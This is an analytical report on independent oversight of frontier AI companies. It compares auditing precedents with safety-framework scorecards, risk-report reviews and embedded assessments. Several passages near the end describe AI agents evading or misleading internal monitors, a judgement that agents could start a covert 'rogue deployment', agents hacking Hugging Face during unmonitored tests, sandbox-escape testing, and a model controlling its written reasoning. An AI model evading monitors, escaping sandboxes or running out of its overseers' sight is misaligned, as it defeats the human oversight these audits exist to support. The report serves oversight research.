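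American accounting had a similar problem. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who challenged the accounts would have risked both fees, and might have had to criticise arrangements that Andersen's own consultants had helped design.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could do for the companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. But companies still hire and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, without success. PCAOB inspectors have since repeatedly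 found careless or box-ticking audits.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Brundage works at AVERI, the pro-auditing group, but he and his colleagues openly acknowledge that financial auditors have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud and that the public often expects more from an audit than auditors promise. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an audit can establish. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

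A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit file with detailed professional standards. AI has no settled equivalent, so an inspector of AI auditors would at first have to check simpler things, such as whether they kept their evidence, declared their conflicts of interest and reported unfavourable results. These checks would still be useful, even if each evaluator guards its reputation carefully because there are so few. Duflo and colleagues point out that American markets dominated by a few firms have not kept reporting reliable without supervision.

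### Industries that check their own work

The FAA allows some employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify parts on its behalf. According to Brundage and colleagues, this delegation had grown so much by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The employees who represented the FAA still worked for Boeing. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers concerned about the schedule often overruled technical experts. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

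The 96% figure is less informative than it looks, because an aircraft has a huge number of routine parts, and delegating those could free the FAA's engineers to study the few that might bring it down. Commercial aviation in rich countries has also achieved an exceptional safety record with a good deal of delegation. The surveys are more damning, because they show that the people meant to act for the regulator were afraid of their employer.

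AI companies already run most of their own safety tests, and a government that struggles to recruit experts would be tempted to leave it that way. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA could at least limit the certification work it delegated to manufacturers, because it had its own engineers and certification rules. An AI regulator that began by accepting companies' results might never develop the expertise to question them.

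Aviation oversight is difficult to apply to AI for two other reasons. An airliner's design stays mostly the same for years after certification, while an AI company can change a model, its tools or its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues report that companies have updated models in the middle of outside tests, and that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks. They propose that audit findings expire automatically when the system changes enough to undermine them. Airlines also lose passengers if people think flying is dangerous, so their commercial interests mostly favour safety. AI companies may have less of this incentive because the people harmed, such as patients at a hospital hacked with the help of an AI model, may never have been their customers.

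FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Google based its plan on, is at least separate from the firms it oversees, and it can fine, suspend or expel brokers. But it has missed major frauds, including Allen Stanford's investment scheme of about $7 billion. A special committee of FINRA's own board reported in 2009 that examiners had received credible warnings about the scheme and had missed several opportunities to investigate. Annual totals of fines and expulsions are a poor guide to FINRA's effectiveness, since they could rise if it caught more of the misconduct or if misconduct became more common.

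FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can expel one without much effect on its budget. A similar body for frontier AI might depend on five or six companies for nearly all its money, and expelling one could remove a sizeable part of the industry. Federal supervision would therefore matter even more for the AI body than for FINRA.

### Inspectors on site

Government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants and large banks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal basis for their presence as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies.

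The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power site. They visit the control room, watch maintenance and safety tests, and read the plant's records of faults. Federal rules require the operator to give them free office space and, once they pass security and radiation checks, the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors move to another site after a limited number of years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

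The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises nationally chartered banks and has teams that work at the largest ones year-round. By law, its examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question the bank's officers under oath. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the agency before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

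An AI evaluator has no comparable right of entry. METR's staff work inside Anthropic by agreement, and the company could decline to renew it. The one-year employment ban would also be harder to apply, because there are so few experts and employers that a strict ban might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

Being on site seems to help inspectors. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides on recent banking research, reports that bank examiners provide information that public data lack, and that they provide more when they work near a bank and examine it in person. Supervisors usually identify troubled banks before they fail. Stricter supervision leads to more and faster bank closures, which saves the deposit insurer money but makes credit harder to get.

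Access alone doesn't determine how strict an inspector will be, as a study of smaller American banks shows. Banks with state charters have both a state and a federal supervisor. After a 1994 law sought to reduce the burden of double examinations, the two began taking turns, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because a bank could not choose whose turn it was, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) could compare how the two treated the same bank under the same rules.

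Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Between 1996 and 2010, the supervisors changed ratings as follows.

| Change in rating | By the federal supervisor | By the state supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades of banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades of banks shared with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 60% | 40% |
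| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues write that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The overall figures work out to about 1.6 federal downgrades for each state downgrade, rising to 2.2 for the more serious downgrades. Federal and state supervisors differed most over the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. State supervisors also tended to reverse federal downgrades, so the average bank's rating rose and fell as its supervisor changed.

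Under federal supervision, banks held slightly more capital, reported slightly more bad loans and made slightly lower profits. States with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and fewer of their banks could repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because a bad local economy could cause both leniency and failures.

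Local unemployment best explained the leniency. State supervisors seem to have gone easy on banks when the local economy was struggling, and some also lacked money and trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that supervisors were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank. The banks in their sample were mostly small and began each turn with a good rating, so the gap might be different at a giant bank or one already in trouble.

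Much of this probably applies to AI. Deciding whether a company's safeguards are adequate takes at least as much judgement as deciding whether a bank has good managers, so two evaluators could easily apply the same standard differently. A government that relies on AI companies for investment and growth has a reason to be lenient, much as state supervisors did. Banning staff from moving between evaluators and companies is still sensible, but it would not address that motive.

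Rotating evaluators among AI companies could expose some of the differences. But Agarwal and colleagues had 15 years of ratings for thousands of banks. With only half a dozen AI companies, a run of harsh reports from one evaluator might only mean that it had visited the worst company.

A regulator can also keep a strong legal right to inspect but become less willing to use it. Seru (2026), one of the economists who conducted the study of alternating supervisors, warned in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* that the Federal Reserve had begun cutting staff and setting a higher bar for enforcement.

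### What Meta lets its Oversight Board decide

Meta created its Oversight Board after several crises over what it allowed on its platforms. The Board can make binding decisions about whether a particular piece of content stays up. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but doesn't have to accept.

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The 75% is the Board's own count. "In part" could cover anything from a nearly complete reform to a minor concession, and Meta could reach a high percentage by accepting the easy recommendations and rejecting the difficult ones.

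Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should set up independent bodies with funding the companies can't take back. Members would serve fixed terms and could be removed only for cause. These bodies would publish their decisions and the reasons for them, and the company would have to respond. Much of this could transfer to AI fairly easily. For example, a board could rule on whether a chatbot should have refused a request or whether a company was right to ban a user, and its published reasons would guide later cases.

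Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a model's release could be very expensive for an AI company. Meta's compliance with small binding decisions is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would accept a large one.

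## Reviews of the documents companies publish

Most people who want to check a frontier AI company have to work from what it publishes. The main documents are safety frameworks; risk reports, in which a company explains why it considers its models' risks acceptable; and model cards, which each describe one model and its test results. Transparency laws now require some of these documents.

Careful readers of these documents can see what a company has promised and how firmly, what it has left out, and how the wording has changed. They can also catch some broken promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. But readers usually can't tell whether a company follows its own procedures, or whether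 the procedures are any good. A company may also be more careful in private than its documents suggest.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The researchers drew their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion was whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

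A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for decent coverage with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Vague wording lost marks, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The criteria fell into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. After the first scoring, two more researchers checked all the results for consistency.

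Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are very low, but Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because it reflects industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. An imaginary company that copied the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%. That figure is more telling because reaching it would require only practices that companies already use, although a practice that works at one company may not suit another.

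The imaginary company scored highest on governance, at 75%, but the real companies' median was 20%. Banks already use boards, auditors and risk officers, so AI companies could adopt them now. By contrast, estimating how likely a model is to cause a disaster may require methods that don't exist yet. The governance scores below include those of Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

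| Safeguard in the framework | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; the other nine 10% or less |
| Senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; the other eight 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; the other seven 0% |
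| Outside audit or review | G42, 90%; Anthropic, 75% | OpenAI 50%; Cohere 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | All 12 scored 0% |

G42 promised a yearly outside audit of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised a review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. Other companies often left outside review to their own discretion or limited it to security.

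SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. A bigger problem is that their method gives a company credit for describing a safeguard, whether or not the safeguard is effective. OpenAI earned 90% for a board committee whose decisions outsiders never see. Companies far from the frontier may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they are less likely to have to keep them.

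### Grades from a panel of experts

Besides safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers benchmark results, outside testing, treatment of whistleblowers, military work and positions on regulation. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators, and gave it to seven outside experts. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered them.

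The experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in the existential safety category, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

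The experts could consider what companies do as well as what they promise, so their ranking differs from SaferAI's. Meta finished one percentage point above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, largely because Meta's framework was more explicit about how disasters might happen, but Google DeepMind is well ahead in the index. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether they agreed on a C or were sharply split.

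The two scorecards also overlap. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own experts did the grading. A few of the index's 37 indicators have little to do with how safely a company operates, such as whether it completed the institute's questionnaire or endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The index is useful for broad comparisons, but small differences, such as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on a scale of about four, mean very little.

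### Promises that changed

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, but it gives no details. The Future of Life Institute reports more specifically that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's panel thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The companies' documents clearly support the charge against Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the case against OpenAI is weaker.

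Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The version of 24 February 2026 removed this requirement. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by careful developers alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for, and blamed a lack of effective regulation.

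Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable. But a pledge to pause matters only when a company would lose something by pausing, and competition is the most obvious reason it would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic could reply that the policy always allowed updates, so it had changed a policy rather than broken a promise, but that would be little comfort to anyone who had relied on the pledge.

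Anthropic has replaced the pledge in its policy with regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and some external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July, so scorecards quickly go out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed the version from May 2025, so the highest-scoring framework in their study is no longer in force. They credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which other companies had not done.

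Google DeepMind changed its framework more quietly, and made some of its commitments vaguer. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and added a provision that lets it weigh a model's risk against the risk competitors already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no change log or clear justification for these edits. The updated framework is also broader, and now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. The company's chief executive has voiced a concern similar to Anthropic's, that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

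In its first framework, OpenAI committed a team to finding new types of risk and admitted that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version. But they gave OpenAI one of the highest scores on pausing, 50%, because it still promises to halt development at the Critical threshold if safeguards fall short. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's dangerous release weakens this promise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, points out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against its competitors, they could all lower their standards together. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework in mid-August 2026, and the new wording will give better evidence of whether it is lowering its standards.

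The clearest case is xAI, which isn't one of ARI's three. Its February 2025 draft said it "would" take various steps, including notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. The final version, from August, said it "may" take most of them. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds.

### METR's review of a risk report

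Reviewers can assess more in a risk report than in a framework, because a risk report requires the company to argue that a particular model is safe enough. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim.

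Anthropic's argument began with the claim that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, and concluded that the risk was low in those too. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they were no longer informative, so the first claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found several faults in it:

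- The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box.
- Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the others, to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no.
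- The survey told employees that their answers would help the company decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table containing the main question was headed with a reference to abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.
- METR's own earlier trials had found that software developers are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

Sixteen people is also a small sample, though METR considered this a minor issue. It recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", surveying more people and using neutral wording. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that don't rely on opinion, such as how much the company spends on research and how efficiently it trains its models.

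Anthropic's reasoning also had faults. AI can speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. If it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Anthropic had not addressed this possibility. It looked less hypothetical by November 2026, when METR, after working inside the company, reported that AI was probably speeding up its research considerably. Anthropic had also offered no argument that AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, though METR thought it probably was.

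METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of customer use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. So Anthropic was probably right, but it could not have had the evidence from customer use when it decided to release the model. With a more capable model, waiting for such evidence could be a serious mistake.

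METR relied partly on unpublished information for these findings. Anthropic gave it the survey questions and told it about the employee who had not answered. METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. METR expected the company to correct the miscounted answer.

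METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also concerned Opus 4.6, was more favorable, finding that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Outside review is still not routine. When Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the August 2026 risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of it, though it had the power to do so.

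### What internal auditors could add

An internal auditor with access to the raw survey answers could have caught the miscounted answer before publication. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers whose work they check don't control what the board hears. Listed companies and banks normally have them. Seven of the 12 AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, including OpenAI and Meta, did not mention internal audit in their frameworks.

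*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things an internal audit team could examine. It could check the models, for example by testing whether filters block dangerous requests. It could check the systems around them, including the security of model weights and the logs of who used an unreleased model. And it could check governance, including whether managers followed the company's rules for approving a release.

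Checking models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts and can delay releases, and the results go out of date quickly. Governance changes more slowly, so an audit of it stays useful for longer and costs less. Gomez and colleagues note that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases in a row. They suggest checking different parts of the company at different intervals. Because employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, they also favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

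Internal audit would help most with internal deployment, which outside evaluators seldom see. But the auditors would still depend on the company for their salaries, and their reports would go to a board that might not act on them. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 but could not keep him out. Internal auditors would also normally report in private, so the public would learn little unless outsiders could see their findings.

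### How much an outside audit can establish

Neither scorecard can show that a company is telling the truth about everything important, and even METR's review cannot. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which set out how much more access auditors would need to come closer to showing this. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could establish | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
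|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews with staff | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; whether the model tested is the one in use | Secret training runs; problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
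| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, training data and safety-related communications | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

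Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general because evaluators can already do it and it is better than a company's unsupported word. The standard is modest, and they admit that it wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and looks at a single system, so the auditor could correctly find that a popular chatbot was safe but miss a riskier model running inside the same company.

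They want AAL-2 for the leading companies soon and suggest, as an example, applying it to any company that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. These companies' models could do the most harm, so a problem missed in an audit would have worse consequences. At AAL-2, auditors would base their conclusions mainly on evidence they had gathered themselves. They would rerun some of the company's tests and compare its written rules with what staff say happens. For the Opus 4.6 survey, auditors could have interviewed the five employees instead of reading summaries.

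AAL-3 and AAL-4 might eventually be needed for very dangerous models, or to verify an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if investment in the methods began soon. AAL-2 required less, but it still needed better ways to protect trade secrets and some agreement on methods. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to hire a verifier once its revenue reached $5 billion, and $1 million is 0.02% of that, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2. Companies would also have to let outsiders read their internal records and question their staff.

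## Assessments by evaluators working inside the companies

In 2026 a few evaluators got access of roughly this kind through embedded assessments, usually while working in the companies' offices. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, has carried out most of these assessments. The evidence therefore comes mainly from METR, and the most detailed evidence concerns one company.

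### What testing from outside misses

Third-party evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release, through an API like the one customers use. These tests can show what a model can do, but they show much less about what could go wrong inside the company, where the same model may write code, run experiments and help train its successor, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. The danger there depends on which systems the company's AI agents can access, what they can do without approval, and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved.

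A company could build a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test remotely. But in a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to verify the copy, and that it would soon be out of date because the real systems change constantly.

Summary figures can mislead too. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, yet its monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests during which its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An evaluator who saw only the percentage would have been reassured, even though a very small share of a company's traffic can contain its most dangerous activity.

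Working on site can also be more secure, because a remote evaluator needs credentials that an attacker could steal. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a lot of its credit, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with credentials for an unreleased model would be a much more attractive target.

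The drawback for the company is that evaluators may overhear trade secrets, or hear from employees about worries that the employees never took to management. Evaluators' notes can also end up in court. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over the report its own security consultant had written. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company-managed devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. These measures would reduce leaks, but under a voluntary scheme, a company that invites scrutiny would still take on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

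### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues list seven things that a company and its evaluators have to settle before they begin.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at a minimum, and other areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Using internal systems; talking to staff; reading documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and a stated reason for any refusal |
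| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses; at regular intervals; after certain events; unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes; regular reviews where continuous work isn't yet feasible |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Settle all of these in advance |
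| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with a narrow redaction right for the company |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; the government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually the government, if a very serious problem remains unresolved |

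On the first question, the paper concentrates on a company's own use of AI. Monitoring usually means that an AI model reads what an AI agent has done and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Evaluators could check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how often they catch bad behaviour, and whether an alarm reaches a person in time. METR found in earlier research that letting monitors read an agent's written reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. That advantage may not last, because OpenAI's Astra is better than its predecessor at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes in that reasoning.

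Security controls matter when monitoring fails. They include sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and limits on the websites, passwords and computing power an agent can use. Evaluators could instruct a capable model to try to escape from a sandbox and see whether anyone notices. They would also run alignment tests to check for deception and gaming of tests throughout a model's life, not just before its release.

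Continuous assessment would keep up with changes to a company's monitoring, but evaluators who move staff into one company have fewer people for research or for testing other companies' models.

One of the paper's ideas for reassuring companies is an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator published anything. This idea is harder to defend, because a company would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad, so readers would see mainly the assessments that went well. None of the paper's escalation options lets an evaluator stop a release.

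### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitors

The first embedded assessment of a frontier company's internal systems took place in March 2026. A staff member at Anthropic initiated it. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming (trying to defeat) some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some were gaps in what the monitors covered, and others made the monitors easier for an agent to mislead. METR called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so someone testing the model from outside would probably never have found it.

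The exercise is good evidence that access can reveal real faults with little effort, since it took one person three weeks. It doesn't show how well the monitoring worked overall. METR's account doesn't cover what happened after an alarm, and Anthropic has said that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. METR has since carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI.

### The Frontier Risk Report

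At about the same time, METR ran a broader assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR saw far more than evaluators usually do, though only the red-teaming exercise at Anthropic was fully embedded work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR grouped the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards).

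METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to make one highly robust, so a company that looked for it and tried to shut it down would probably have succeeded. METR expected this to change substantially within months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its conclusion was a judgement about what could happen, not a finding that agents had done it. METR assessed companies, whereas most earlier evaluations covered single models just before launch and so would have missed a dangerous model that was never released.

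The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they did decide which non-public facts it could include. METR was unusually frank about the other concessions it had made:

- A company could leave at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.
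- METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details without any notice to the reader.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The last of these deprives readers of useful information. A customer, investor or regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, and METR was probably better placed than anyone else to tell them.

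### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In its largest assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

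*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given them. It worked from records and from what researchers told it.

Its main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they rose after that. METR's estimates are below, and the last column converts each into months of progress at the earlier pace.

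| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period | Earlier progress now made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers each model's score but not the choice of which models to compare. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'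 models.

METR considered non-public evidence as well as AECI, and most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because a benchmark needs questions with gradable answers, and much of research consists of deciding which question to ask.

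Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models made that interpretation much less convincing and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders apparently underestimated the pace, partly because they couldn't see the newest models.

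METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was a guess. If the rate has doubled, this guess implies that Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest, and the company's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

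### What a doubled rate means

A doubled rate doesn't mean that Anthropic's models have become twice as capable or that its researchers work twice as fast. If AI caused the doubling, the researchers have probably sped up by much more, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

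In her model, progress comes from training with more computing and from finding better algorithms. AI helps with the algorithms, while computing keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require algorithms to contribute three, or three times as much as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

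Researchers also need computing to run their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing are equally important and uses a standard economic formula in which

progress on algorithms = √(labour × experimental computing).

If computing stays the same, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so finding improvements three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra considers a range of two to three times, which would take four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the labour needed today may be about ten times as much.

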